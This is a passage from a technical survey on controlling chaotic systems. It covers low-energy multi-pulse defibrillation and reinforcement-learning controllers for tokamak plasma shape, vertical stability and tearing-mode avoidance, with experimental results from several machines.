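A standard defibrillator avoids this limit by sending current through the whole heart. The Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization's *Control of Spatio-temporal Chaos in the Heart* gives 1,000 volts and 30 amperes for 12 milliseconds as typical values for the automated type found in airports. If the voltage and current stayed constant, the shock would deliver 360 joules. The shock is thought to excite so much of the available tissue that the fibrillating waves have nowhere to travel, after which a normal rhythm can resume. But it can cause pain and tissue damage, and it may worsen the patient's prognosis.

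In 2011 Stefan Luther, Flavio Fenton and colleagues reported a gentler alternative called low-energy anti-fibrillation pacing (LEAP), which uses several weak pulses. It built on *Termination of Atrial Fibrillation Using Pulsed Low-Energy Far-Field Stimulation* (Fenton, Luther and colleagues, 2009), which reported experiments on dog atria outside the body. Each pulse creates an electric field across the tissue, which alters the voltage across cell membranes wherever electrical conductivity changes sharply, such as at the wall of a blood vessel. If the change in voltage is large enough and the cells have recovered from the previous wave, a new wave starts there. The vessel acts as a "virtual electrode", with no wire leading to it.

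New waves that start near the core of a rotating wave can extinguish it. Later pulses act on the remaining waves, synchronizing more of the tissue until no rotating wave is left. According to *Virtual electrodes around anatomical structures and their roles in defibrillation*, a standard shock can be assumed to start waves at all the irregularities, while a weak pulse starts them only where its local effect is strong enough. The field strength therefore determines the number of control sites. Hornung (2013), in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Termination on the Vascular and Organ Scale*, scanned the blood vessels of dog and pig hearts and found that vessel sizes follow a power law, which can be used to predict how the tissue responds to a field.

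*Toward panoramic in situ mapping of action potential propagation in transgenic hearts* summarises the 2011 results. Five pulses ended atrial fibrillation in living beagles with an average energy saving of 84% compared with a single standard shock, and the saving was 85% for ventricular fibrillation in tissue outside the body. The Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization's *A LEAP in controlling cardiac fibrillation* describes the 84% as a saving in pulse energy. If it applies to each pulse, the five together deliver about 80% as much energy as the single shock, and the main gain is that no pulse is strong. This could still benefit patients, since Aron and his colleagues attribute the harm a shock does to the high currents it induces.

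Other experiments support the method but leave the size of the energy reduction uncertain. In *Terminating Ventricular Fibrillation Using Pulsed Far-Field Stimulation in Whole Rabbit Hearts*, Squires reported a 95% success rate in isolated rabbit hearts with pulses below 2 joules. That energy is not directly comparable with the 360 joules of an external defibrillator, which must act through the chest on a much larger heart. Hornung tested pigs and dogs, using both living animals and isolated hearts, and found average energy reductions of up to 70%. Pulses slower than the fibrillation's dominant frequency worked better than faster ones.

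The operator usually bases the interval between LEAP's pulses on the dominant frequency of the fibrillation, then delivers the whole series without tracking the waves or measuring again. This open-loop method can work on a chaotic system because the target state is stable. Once the voltage everywhere has fallen below the threshold for excitation, the fibrillation cannot restart by itself. Many different wave patterns can lead to that quiet state, so the operator does not need to know which path the tissue will take. Fibrillation often even ends without treatment, though usually far too late to save the patient. The ribbon's controller, by contrast, had to keep correcting because its target orbit was unstable. Some methods of suppressing turbulence in fusion plasmas also act on it in bulk, without following individual eddies.

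### The search for better timing

The 2011 results immediately raised doubts about clinical use. In Scientific American's *Kinder, Gentler Defibrillator Uses Multiple, Small Jolts* (2011), the researcher Richard Gray pointed out that the team had shown success in living animals only in the atria, while the need is greatest in the ventricles. He added that nobody knew how the method would perform in a diseased heart, whose geometry may differ. Luther and Fenton replied that preliminary experiments on the ventricles of living animals had gone well, and Luther saw no reason the technique could not reach the clinic.

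Fourteen years later, Aron and his colleagues wrote that nobody had found a viable low-energy protocol as effective as traditional defibrillation. Much of the recent work tries to close this gap by timing the pulses better. Aron's group simulated a small sheet of heart tissue and applied each series of pulses to copies of the same fibrillation episode at 1,001 different starting times. For a single pulse, the success rate varied by as much as 80 percentage points depending on its timing. Series of five or ten pulses were less sensitive to timing, but even the least sensitive protocols varied by 10 to 20 points.

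The best moment generally differed for each protocol and each episode, so a doctor could not look it up in advance. Aron and his colleagues concluded that feedback before each shock may be the only practical way to benefit from timing. Such feedback could be much simpler than tracking an orbit. In *Chaos control in cardiac dynamics*, Suth, Luther and Lilienkamp (2024) tracked only the average voltage across the tissue instead of the position of every wave. In simulations of four types of excitable tissue, they achieved high success rates by delivering weak pulses just after that average reached a local minimum.

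Researchers have also used computers to search for better pulse sequences. *Optimising low-energy defibrillation in 2D cardiac tissue with a genetic algorithm* (2023) describes a method that repeatedly varies and recombines the most successful sequences. Its results depend on how well the simulation represents a real heart, and the researchers had to add the effect of the virtual electrodes by hand because two-dimensional tissue models do not produce it. Aron's group made a similar simplification, with each pulse injecting current at randomly placed sites. They could not measure the currents that a real field induces, so their pulse strengths do not translate directly into defibrillator settings.

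In simulations for *Pulsed low-energy stimulation initiates electric turbulence in cardiac tissue* (2021), Majumder, Hussaini and colleagues found that weak pulses can also start the turbulence that LEAP is meant to end. Making the pulses stronger does not always help, because in some protocols that Aron and his colleagues simulated, increasing the strength lowered the success rate over part of the range. They also reported that, as of May 2025, no one had tested the effect of starting time in practice for any multi-pulse protocol in the literature.

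## Shaping fusion plasma with learned magnetic control

A fusion plasma is turbulent inside, and its operators cannot follow each eddy. The plasma's outer boundary is much easier to control because magnetic sensors surround it, coils can push on all of it at once, and its position and shape obey equations that engineers have used for decades. Since 2022, researchers on several machines have replaced parts of the usual control system with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

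### How a tokamak holds its plasma

Fusion requires a plasma far too hot for any solid container, so a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine, holds it with magnetic fields. Charged particles move easily along magnetic field lines but not across them, so field lines that stay inside the ring keep most of the particles away from the wall.

The main coils produce a field that runs around the ring. On its own, this field would let particles drift out, so operators also drive an electric current through the plasma, usually by induction from a coil in the hole of the ring. The current adds a field that circles the plasma's cross-section. Together, the two fields make the field lines wind around the ring in helices, which is crucial for confinement (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025). Further coils, called poloidal field coils, run around the ring above, below and beside the plasma. By changing the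 currents in them, operators can move, squeeze or stretch the plasma.

The shape of a plasma's cross-section affects how well the plasma holds heat and where its exhaust goes. Elongation is the height of the cross-section divided by its width, and triangularity measures how closely it resembles a letter D. Many plasmas have an X-point, a place on the boundary where the magnetic surface crosses itself. Particles that escape near it flow to plates built to take the heat.

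### Why a tall plasma is unstable

An elongated plasma holds its heat better, but it is harder to keep in place. To stretch the plasma, operators run currents through coils above and below it in the same direction as the plasma's own current. Parallel currents attract, so the coils pull the plasma up and down, and the two pulls balance at only one height. If the plasma drifts slightly upwards, the upper coils pull harder and the lower ones more weakly, so it drifts further.

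The metal vessel slows this motion. A moving plasma induces currents in the wall that push it back, but electrical resistance makes those currents fade, which lets the plasma keep moving. A small displacement therefore grows exponentially.

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) gives growth rates for a plasma's displacement of 150 per second at an elongation of 1.44 and more than 1,400 per second at 1.9. The displacement doubles about every 4.6 milliseconds at the lower rate and every 0.5 milliseconds at the higher one. If growth stayed exponential at the higher rate, a 1-millimetre displacement would exceed 25 centimetres after eight doublings, or 4 milliseconds.

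When control fails, the plasma can strike the wall and end in a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement that puts heavy loads on the machine. Xing, Ma and colleagues counted 95 disruptions in 251 discharges on EXL-50U, a compact Chinese machine, and attributed 77% of them to vertical displacement (*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, 2026).

The instability is fast but simple. Like a broom balanced on a palm, the plasma is unstable but not chaotic, and it has only one unstable direction. Xing and colleagues began with a model of 386 variables, all of them currents in the coils, the surrounding metal and the plasma, and were able to reduce its vertical response to two variables, with one growing mode and one decaying mode. A fibrillating heart cannot be reduced this way, because each independent region adds its own unstable directions.

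### Conventional control

While a discharge is running, operators infer the plasma's boundary from the magnetic fields and fluxes around the vessel and the currents in the coils, because they cannot measure the boundary directly. They use the Grad-Shafranov equation, which expresses the balance between magnetic forces and the plasma's pressure. A reconstruction program searches for the solution that best fits the measurements. According to Subbotin and colleagues, existing programs take 1 to 2 milliseconds per reconstruction.

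The control system then compares the reconstructed plasma with the target and corrects the difference. Most machines use PID controllers for this, named after their proportional, integral and derivative terms. If e is the difference between the target and the measured value, the correction is

u = K_p·e + K_i·∫e dt + K_d·de/dt

The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term adds up past errors, so that even a small offset eventually produces a correction large enough to remove it. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps oscillations. Engineers tune the three constants for each quantity they want to control.

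DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, has two such loops. One compares the reconstructed boundary with a set of target points and adjusts 18 shaping coils, 4,000 times a second. The other holds the vertical position and runs 20,000 times a second. To reach that speed, it skips the reconstruction and estimates the plasma's height from a weighted sum of magnetic readings. *Praxist* (2026) describes how MAST Upgrade in England similarly used separate controllers for the shape, the vertical position and the plasma current in its 2022–2023 campaign.

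These systems usually work well, but according to Degrave and colleagues, they require engineering effort whenever researchers want a new plasma shape. Engineers have to compute the coil currents for the new shape in advance, then design the separate loops so that they do not interfere with one another, and adjust the constants as the plasma changes during a discharge.

### The 2022 experiment in Lausanne

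The AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, tried to replace this whole arrangement with one neural network. They used TCV, a research tokamak with a vessel 1.5 metres high and about half a metre wide. The network received the targets for the experiment and 92 measurements: 34 of magnetic flux, 38 of the local magnetic field, 19 of the coil currents and one of the difference between two of those currents. From these it calculated a voltage for each of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second. At the highest growth rate in the experiment, that allowed about five corrections per doubling time.

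The network learned entirely in simulation. The simulator combined the Grad-Shafranov equation with circuit equations for the coils, the vessel and the total plasma current. It described the pressure and current inside the plasma by simple curves, fitted to the total current and two adjustable numbers, instead of modeling how heat and current spread.

For each experiment, the researchers wrote a reward function. At every step, the function converted the error in each target quantity to a score between 0 and 1, then combined the scores, giving extra weight to the worst one. A run ended early with a large penalty if the simulated plasma broke an operating limit, such as the maximum current in a coil.

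The training algorithm, maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, used two networks. An "actor" chose the voltages, and a "critic" estimated how much reward would follow from each choice. The actor had to finish its calculation within 50 microseconds on TCV's computer, so it was small and had no memory. The critic ran only during training, so it could be larger and have a memory, which let it infer parts of the plasma's state from a series of measurements. Critics without memory did worse even when they had more than four times as many parameters. Training usually took one to three days with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel.

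The researchers prepared the network for differences between the simulator and the machine. They added measurement noise and delays, and varied the plasma's electrical resistance, pressure and current profile from run to run without giving the network the values, so it had to learn responses that worked across the whole range. They also penalised the network for entering states that the simulator represented poorly.

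On TCV, a conventional controller created each plasma and held it until a preset moment, when the learned controller took over without retraining. In the basic test, the learned controller raised the plasma current, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 centimetres, formed an X-point and then reversed these changes. Other tests required more unusual shapes. The errors below are root-mean-square values from the real machine.

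| Plasma on TCV | Shape error (cm) | Current error (kA) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of changes | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Elongation of 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Reversed D shape (triangularity of −0.8) | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| "Snowflake" with two X-points | 0.65 | 0.50 |

For the basic test, Degrave and colleagues considered errors of 2 centimetres and 5 kiloamperes acceptable. The smallest shape errors are hard to interpret, because the reconstruction used to measure them typically agrees with camera images only to within about a centimetre. The snowflake was less accurate than its shape error suggests. The controller brought the two X-points from 34 centimetres apart to 6.6, but they missed their target positions by an average of 3.7 centimetres.

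In the most unusual test, the controller kept two plasmas, or "droplets", in the vessel at once for the full 200 milliseconds planned, while raising the current in each. The researchers thought conventional methods could probably have done this too, but only after extensive design work. For the learned controller, they changed the starting state in the simulator and wrote a new reward function.

The controller sometimes met its targets in ways that nobody had specified. When the researchers set targets only for position and current, it made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. However, some quantities, including elongation, settled at a constant distance from their targets. A PID controller's integral term would correct such an offset, but the learned controller had no memory in which to add up past errors.

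### Better accuracy and faster training

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, set out to reduce these offsets, improve accuracy and shorten the training. Many of the gains in accuracy came from changing the reward. The score for a shape error e had the form

score = 2 / (1 + 19^((e − good)/(bad − good))), with a maximum of 1

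so an error equal to "good" earned a score of 1, and an error equal to "bad" earned 0.1. The original settings were 0.5 centimetres for good and 5 for bad. The network therefore gained nothing by reducing an error below half a centimetre. The new settings were 0 and 2.5 centimetres, under which an error of 0.5 centimetres scores only 0.71. In a simulated test of holding a fixed shape, this change reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres, or by 65%.

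The stricter reward could also prevent learning. At an error of 10 centimetres, the original formula gives a score of about 0.004 and the stricter one about 0.00002, so a network that is still far from the target gets almost no signal when it improves. Networks trained on the snowflake with a strict reward from the start usually failed to form the shape. Training with the original reward and tightening it afterwards worked better, reducing the simulated error in the X-points' positions by 57%.

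To correct the offset in plasma current, the researchers gave the network the average error so far as an extra input, which acts much like the integral term of a PID controller. In simulation, this greatly reduced the offset, though shape errors rose slightly.

Training was slow because the simulator took about two seconds to compute each step, so one simulated second of plasma, or 10,000 steps, took more than five hours. A network also had to master the early part of a discharge before it could practise the later part. The researchers divided the discharge into three pieces and let some copies of the simulator start in the middle. This cut the time to reach a nearly perfect score in the basic test from about 40 hours to 10. A controller trained this way then ran on TCV without any visible problem where the pieces met.

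Improvements in simulation only partly carried over to the machine. In the fixed-shape test, the average error on TCV was 1.21 centimetres with an older controller and 0.70 with an updated one. A controller trained with a stricter reward did better than both in simulation, at 0.18 centimetres, but its error on TCV was 0.86. Tracey and colleagues suspected that the plasma's resistance was close to the edge of the range used in training. Each TCV figure comes from a single discharge, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.86 may also be due to chance.

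The snowflake test on TCV had a similar result. The error in the X-points' positions was 1.74 centimetres, about half the 3.66 centimetres of the earlier experiment. But 0.58 seconds after the handover, growing vertical oscillations caused a disruption that ended the plasma.

### Learned control on other tokamaks

Researchers on HL-3, a tokamak in Chengdu, replaced a slow physics simulator with a faster model learned from data. In *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on records of 832 discharges to predict the plasma's current, position and shape one millisecond ahead. To simulate a whole discharge, the network has to use its own predictions as inputs, so its errors accumulate. To counter this, the researchers gradually replaced real data with the network's predictions during training, so that it learned to tolerate these errors.

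This simulator was fast enough to train a controller in 22 minutes on one consumer graphics card. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, is expected to need at least 30 minutes between discharges, so a team could in principle train a new controller in the gap. In simulation, the controller followed the target current with an error of 2.55 kiloamperes, or 0.85%. On the real HL-3, it controlled 17 coils 1,000 times a second for 400 milliseconds and followed targets for current and shape. In a shorter hardware test, the researchers lowered both triangularity targets by 0.2 from their training values, and the plasma came within 0.02 of the new targets in about 60 milliseconds.

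A simulator learned from data is less reliable outside the conditions it was trained on. When Wu and colleagues trained theirs only on discharges of 300 to 600 kiloamperes, it underestimated the current of a 700-kiloampere discharge by about 150 kiloamperes. Adding two to four discharges at the higher current to the training data removed about 90% of the error.

At DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues returned to a physics simulator, but one that also modelled the spread of heat. Their controllers used raw magnetic signals, without reconstruction, and set the coil power supplies 4,000 times a second. Each controller held one fixed shape. In tests on the machine, the better ones generally kept the average shape error below about 1.2 centimetres, though the vertical position of the X-point was typically off by about 4 centimetres. In one discharge, the researchers switched off the separate vertical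 control loop, which ran 20,000 times a second, and control quality did not change.

*Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, May 2026) presented a controller for changing plasma shapes. The team selected 120 varied shapes from more than 329,000 plasma states recorded at DIII-D, and during training they switched the target to another of these shapes every quarter of a second. They also disabled a random 30% of the magnetic sensors in each training run, so that one controller would learn to work with whatever sensors remained.

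The study's headline figure, a mean shape error of 2.01 centimetres, was measured in simulation on one fixed shape absent from the training set. For the most extreme shapes, the simulated error reached 5.2 centimetres. The researchers also disabled the 33 of 114 sensors that had been unavailable in real DIII-D sessions. Across all 120 shapes, the simulated error then averaged 4.1 centimetres, compared with 3.4 for a controller trained specifically for that set of missing sensors.

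They also tested the controller on DIII-D itself and compared it with the machine's conventional controller in a second, independent simulator. The table gives mean shape errors in centimetres.

| Task | Learned, training simulator | Learned, second simulator | Conventional, second simulator | Learned, real DIII-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a fixed shape | 4.02 | 4.50 | 1.87 | 3.41 |
| Hold the X-point at a radius of 1.36 m | 4.19 | 3.42 | 2.73 | 2.58 |
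| Move the X-point to 1.31 m | 5.59 | 3.73 | 2.65 | 3.16 |

The conventional controller was more accurate in every comparison, although engineers had tuned it for these conditions. On the machine, the learned controller misplaced the X-point by 6.9 centimetres in the first task, a much larger error than in either simulator. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the real sensors may have a constant bias that the conventional reconstruction already corrects. The learned controller's main advantage is that it tolerates missing sensors, but so far only those missing from the start. Handling sensors that fail during a discharge is left for future work.

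Two studies from August 2026 compare learned and PID control on the real EXL-50U. Xing and colleagues used a learned controller for vertical stabilisation, the hardest task, in more than ten discharges. In the seven they analysed closely, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as with PID, and it used less coil voltage. In their simulations, adding an integral term again helped the learned controller, which had followed a moving target less accurately than PID and now followed it more accurately.

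In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues used a learned controller for the plasma current and radial position and left the vertical position to a fast PID loop. The learned controller ran for up to 650 milliseconds. In a comparison of two discharges, the average radial offset was 0.5 centimetres with the learned controller and 1.6 centimetres with PID. The average current error was almost the same, but the current fluctuated more under learned control. The team had trained the controller on plasmas that touch the wall, and it could not fully sustain plasmas with an X-point.

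Other groups are applying learning to only part of the task. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports an experiment on MAST Upgrade in which neural networks supplied "virtual circuits" during the discharge. Each virtual circuit is a combination of coil currents that changes one feature of the plasma's shape with little effect on the others.

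*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, November 2026) extends the approach beyond shape and position, so far only in simulation. The controller adjusts the current, heating and elongation of an ITER-sized plasma every half second. The targets are chosen values of the plasma's stored energy and of the safety factor, which describes how tightly the field lines wind. The controller remained effective without retraining when the researchers changed the model of heat loss.

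### Boundary control and turbulence

The TCV controller was trained in a simulator that contained no turbulence, so it could not learn how to respond to eddies. It still worked on a real, turbulent plasma without retraining, which shows that controlling the boundary evidently did not require that ability. The result is good evidence against the occasional description of these experiments as taming plasma turbulence.

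The later simulators that include heat do not contain eddies either, and represent turbulence by its average effect, as a rate at which heat leaks outwards. The controllers also cannot steer eddies, because their sensors sit outside the plasma and measure the combined magnetic field of large regions, and their coils act on the plasma as a whole.

The controllers regulate only a few quantities, which are easy to estimate. Sorokin and colleagues specify a target shape with 11 numbers, and Wu and colleagues use six, plus the plasma current. On EXL-50U, Guo and colleagues locate the centre of the plasma with only four magnetic probes. To find its height, they subtract the readings of the two lower probes from those of the two upper ones, then divide by the plasma current and a calibration constant. The coils are more than strong enough to control these quantities because their fields determine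 where the plasma can be in balance.

The plasma's interior still affects its boundary through overall pressure. When Subbotin and colleagues used one of their earlier controllers on a plasma with more heating than the controller's reference case, the outer edge moved noticeably closer to the wall. Later controllers, trained with a different treatment of pressure, did not have this problem. The boundary's shape also affects the interior, since some shapes lose less heat than others. Choosing such a shape may reduce the heat that turbulence carries away, but it does not stop the turbulence.

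### What learning added

Learned control did not consistently outperform conventional control in these comparisons. On EXL-50U, it controlled the vertical position about as accurately as PID, the radial position better and the current less steadily. In simulations of DIII-D, it was less accurate than the conventional controller. Researchers had also controlled snowflake plasmas on TCV before anyone applied reinforcement learning to the task. Xing and colleagues report that PID and similar methods remain the standard for vertical control on most machines, including TCV and DIII-D.

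The clearer benefit is in design, because a team can describe the plasma it wants and let training find suitable voltages for all the coils together, instead of designing several loops that must not disturb one another. Guo and colleagues trained their controller in 30 to 40 minutes and estimate that tuning PID loops by hand typically takes days to weeks. That comparison excludes the work of building the simulator, modelling the power supplies and writing the reward. Much of this work carries over to later experiments on the same machine, so teams that often try new shapes should save the most time.

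Learned controllers can also adapt poorly to large changes in the target plasma, even though they are easy to retrain. In simulation, Tracey and colleagues took a controller trained for one plasma position and used it to hold the plasma lower in the vessel. Its score fell from 98.5 to 97.3 out of 100 when the target was 2 centimetres lower, and to 33.5 when it was 20 centimetres lower. For the 20-centimetre shift, training the existing controller further was less effective than training a new one. Training on many shapes at once, as in the 2026 DIII-D study, is one way to widen the range of plasmas a controller can handle.

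A reward function can also omit something the machine needs. The controller that Guo and colleagues trained for current and position relied heavily on one pair of shaping coils and left several others almost unused. The researchers warn that this could weaken vertical stability in more demanding plasmas, because the reward did not include it. Degrave and colleagues note that penalties in simulation do not guarantee safe behaviour on the machine. For tokamaks that cannot tolerate certain disruptions, they recommend a simpler backup controller or an automatic shutdown system.

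## Preventing instabilities and reducing turbulence in fusion plasmas

Even when magnetic control holds a plasma's boundary in place, large-scale instabilities inside the plasma can end a discharge within milliseconds. Small-scale turbulence constantly carries heat from the core to the edge, so the plasma needs more heating to stay hot. Operators limit both problems mainly by changing the conditions that produce them, because much of the motion is too fast or too complicated to correct.

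### Tearing modes and disruptions

Magnetic field lines in a tokamak wind around nested surfaces. The safety factor, q, is the number of circuits a line makes the long way around the ring for each circuit the short way. Where q is a ratio of small whole numbers, the line closes on itself after a few circuits. At q = 2, it closes after two circuits the long way and one the short way.

A tearing mode is an instability that begins on such a surface. The plasma's slight electrical resistance allows field lines there to break and rejoin, forming separate loops called magnetic islands. Heat travels quickly along field lines, so it leaks across an island much faster than across intact surfaces.

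Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, explain that the growth of an island classically depends on a stability index:

Δ′ = the jump in (1/ψ)·(dψ/dx) across the surface

Here ψ is the magnetic flux and x is the distance from the surface. If Δ′ is positive, islands grow by themselves. If it is negative, an initial disturbance can still grow, because pressure differences drive part of the plasma's current. An island evens out the pressure inside it and so removes some of that current, which makes the island larger. Higher pressure therefore tends to raise the risk of tearing, but a power plant needs high pressure to produce much energy.

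Tearing modes are the leading cause of disruptions, in which the plasma loses first its heat and then its current within milliseconds (*A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus*, 2026). Seo and colleagues warn that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the inner surfaces of ITER. ITER's standard operating plan is particularly vulnerable to disruptions because it uses a low safety factor of about 3 near the edge, which puts the q = 2 surface close to the wall. The plasma will also rotate slowly, which makes it easier for an island to lock to the wall and cause a disruption.

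### Steering around the unstable region

Seo and colleagues tried to keep plasmas in the DIII-D tokamak out of the conditions in which tearing begins. Physics simulations of tearing are too slow to run during a discharge, so they trained a neural network on past experiments to predict how likely tearing is 25 milliseconds later. They call its output, a number between 0 and 1, tearability.

They then used this network as the training environment for a second one, the controller. The controller received profiles of electron density, electron temperature, rotation, safety factor and pressure, each given at 33 points from the core to the edge. It used these to set the total power of the neutral beams, which heat the plasma with fast atoms, and the triangularity of the plasma's upper half. The existing control system converted these commands into coil currents and a power level for each of the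 eight beams.

The reward balanced pressure against risk:

R = β_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

Here β_N is the normalised pressure, a standard measure of the plasma's pressure relative to its magnetic field, current and size. T is the predicted tearability, and k is the highest tearability the researchers chose to accept. With k = 0.5 and β_N = 2.3, a tearability of 0.45 gives a reward of 2.3, while a tearability of 0.55 gives −0.05. Because the reward drops so sharply above the threshold, the controller learns to prioritise staying below it over raising the pressure.

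The team compared discharges under conventional and learned control in conditions similar to ITER's standard plan.

| Control | Setting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Hold β_N at 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| Conventional | Hold β_N at 1.7 | Stable |
| Learned | k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| Learned | k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end of the main phase |
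| Learned | k = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end, with tearability near 0.7 from 3.5 s |
| Learned | Extra radio-frequency heating | Fault in current control at 3.1 s, later disruption |

The controller trained with k = 0.5 achieved a higher pressure over the whole discharge than the stable conventional case by continually adjusting both actuators as the profiles changed. The conventional controller held one pressure target.

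At k = 0.2, the most cautious setting, the network forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, but the controller could not reduce the beam power. The power was already at the minimum that operators had set to keep the plasma in the high-confinement mode, an operating state with reduced turbulence. The researchers had left this minimum out of the training, and a cautious controller reaches it often. The other disruption followed a fault unrelated to the learned controller. The controller had brought the tearability back below the threshold before the plasma ended for lack of current.

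Before the team switched to learned control, every discharge in the session except the low-pressure one had disrupted. Two of the four learned-control discharges in the table ran to the planned end, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The researchers did not assign the control method at random, and they judged the risk during each discharge partly with the same network they had used for training. Low tearability therefore shows that the controller did what it learned to do. Evidence that the plasma was stable has to come from the absence of tearing itself. Seo and colleagues argue that their discharges carry more weight than usual because each contains many control decisions. Those decisions help in judging how the controller responds to changes, but each discharge still has only one final outcome.

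An earlier controller on DIII-D switched the beam power in response to tearability. This rule can fail because tearability does not always rise with pressure, and in some conditions more heating makes tearing less likely. The learned controller also worked at an edge safety factor (q) of about 3 instead of 4. Fusion gain is proportional to β_N/q², so this change would raise it by about 78% at the same pressure, but would also make tearing more likely.

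### Avoidance and correction

Controllers correct vertical displacements after they begin, but this approach works poorly for tearing modes. Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpreting AI for Fusion* that islands on the q = 2 surface are difficult to remove once they appear and seriously degrade the plasma while they last. According to Seo and colleagues, a disruption in ITER-like conditions often comes before suppression can succeed.

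Avoidance has to start before there is any island to measure, so it depends on a forecast that arrives early enough for the actuators to take effect. Farre-Kaga and colleagues estimate that changes in beam power or microwave heating affect the plasma in about 100 milliseconds. In the two discharges that Seo and colleagues analysed for warning time, the network could forecast an instability 200 and 300 milliseconds ahead, which leaves a modest margin. The same actuators would be too slow to control a vertical displacement that doubles every half a millisecond.

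In other respects avoidance is less demanding, because the operator only has to keep the plasma within a safe region, not predict the exact form of the instability or hold the plasma on an exact path. But false alarms reduce performance, and success is harder to recognise because a plasma that does not tear might have been stable anyway.

Some instabilities can be controlled with less warning. On J-TEXT, a tokamak in Wuhan, a neural network predicts disruptions caused by excessive density about 40 milliseconds ahead on average, and the control system responds by closing a gas valve. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) describes a controller for Alfvén eigenmodes, waves driven by fast particles, that acts after the waves appear. A network detects the waves in temperature measurements taken a million times a second, and the controller changes the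 beam power in proportion to the difference between the waves' strength and a target. Changing the beam power acts on the cause of the waves, because the beams supply the fast particles.

### Redirecting microwaves before a tear

A second tearing-avoidance experiment on DIII-D combined a machine-learned forecast with a simple rule for acting on it. Farre-Kaga and colleagues trained their predictor on 6,050 past discharges, 1,476 of which contained tearing modes. Given one plasma that is about to tear and one that is not, it rates the first as the higher risk about 85% of the time. At a typical alarm level, it gave more than 500 milliseconds of warning for most of the tearing modes it detected.

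The controller steered microwave beams, which heat the plasma and drive current where mirrors aim them. The beams normally drove current off-centre to maintain a high-performance plasma. When the predicted risk rose above 10%, the controller redirected one microwave source to the q = 2 surface, and above 20% it redirected a second. Current driven there can replace the current that an island would remove.

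In the reference discharge, which had no such control, the predictor raised the alarm at 2.3 seconds and a tearing mode appeared at 2.7 seconds. Three later discharges under the same conditions, but with the microwaves redirected, stayed free of tearing. In *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, Rothstein, Seo and colleagues report that they held every other actuator constant. This makes the comparison cleaner than in the earlier experiment, although it still covers only a few discharges from one session.

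The predictor was right in 9 of the session's 11 discharges. It failed in two at lower plasma current, where an instability with a different pattern triggered the tearing. It could not detect this trigger because the researchers had excluded magnetic fluctuations from its inputs, having used those signals to label the training data. They later analysed how much each profile contributed to the predicted risk and found that core electron temperature and the peaking of rotation towards the centre mattered most.

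### Learning from past discharges

Because rotation affects stability, researchers have also tried to control the plasma's whole rotation profile. They had no accurate simulator for training a controller, and training one by trial and error on the machine would be expensive and risky. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains the controller on a fixed record of past operation. Its main weakness is that the record covers only some of the possible actions. A controller can learn to exploit errors in a model built from the record and then fail on the machine.

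Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, used about 18,000 past DIII-D discharges to train 25 neural networks, each a plausible model of the plasma's response. They then trained a controller on these models, picking one at random for each practice run so that the controller would not depend on the errors of any single model. Every 20 milliseconds the controller set the beams' power and torque, the gas supply and the microwave power.

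The team tested the controller on the real machine in one discharge. It responded sensibly when the target changed, but the rotation stayed a steady distance from the target. Late in the discharge, rotation near the core jumped for reasons the researchers could not explain, then returned towards the target without any help from the controller. Tracking was better in simulation, largely because the training data contained smooth profiles reconstructed after each discharge, while the controller on the machine used noisier real-time estimates. The training data also spans more than a decade of upgrades, so some of it comes from earlier configurations of the machine.

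A controller can combine a learned model with conventional optimisation instead of learning a full control policy. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* reports that such a controller accurately controlled both rotation and density profiles on the same tokamak, recalculating the best actuator settings every 20 milliseconds.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (Bao, Sonker and colleagues, 2026) presents RL4F, a benchmark for comparing learning methods. It contains 5,882 discharges and four tasks: tracking the profiles of rotation, density, temperature and pressure. Methods that first build a model of the plasma usually did best, but no single method was best at every task. RAMBO, for example, was the most accurate for rotation and the least accurate for density and temperature.

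All the benchmark's results come from simulation. A learned model of DIII-D generated the training data and served as the test environment, so a high score does not show that a controller could control the real machine. The rankings also depend on the set-up. In the simulated rotation tests that Sonker and colleagues ran on three discharges, MOPO ranked 12th of 13 methods and MOBILE ranked third. In the RL4F rotation task, which used 300 test discharges, MOPO ranked third of 12 and MOBILE ranked last.

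Learned controllers for removing existing islands are at an earlier stage. *Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control* (2026) describes one that aims a microwave beam using feedback about the island's width, but no information about where the beam lands relative to the island. It was trained in a synthetic environment that does not represent any particular tokamak.

### Shutting a plasma down

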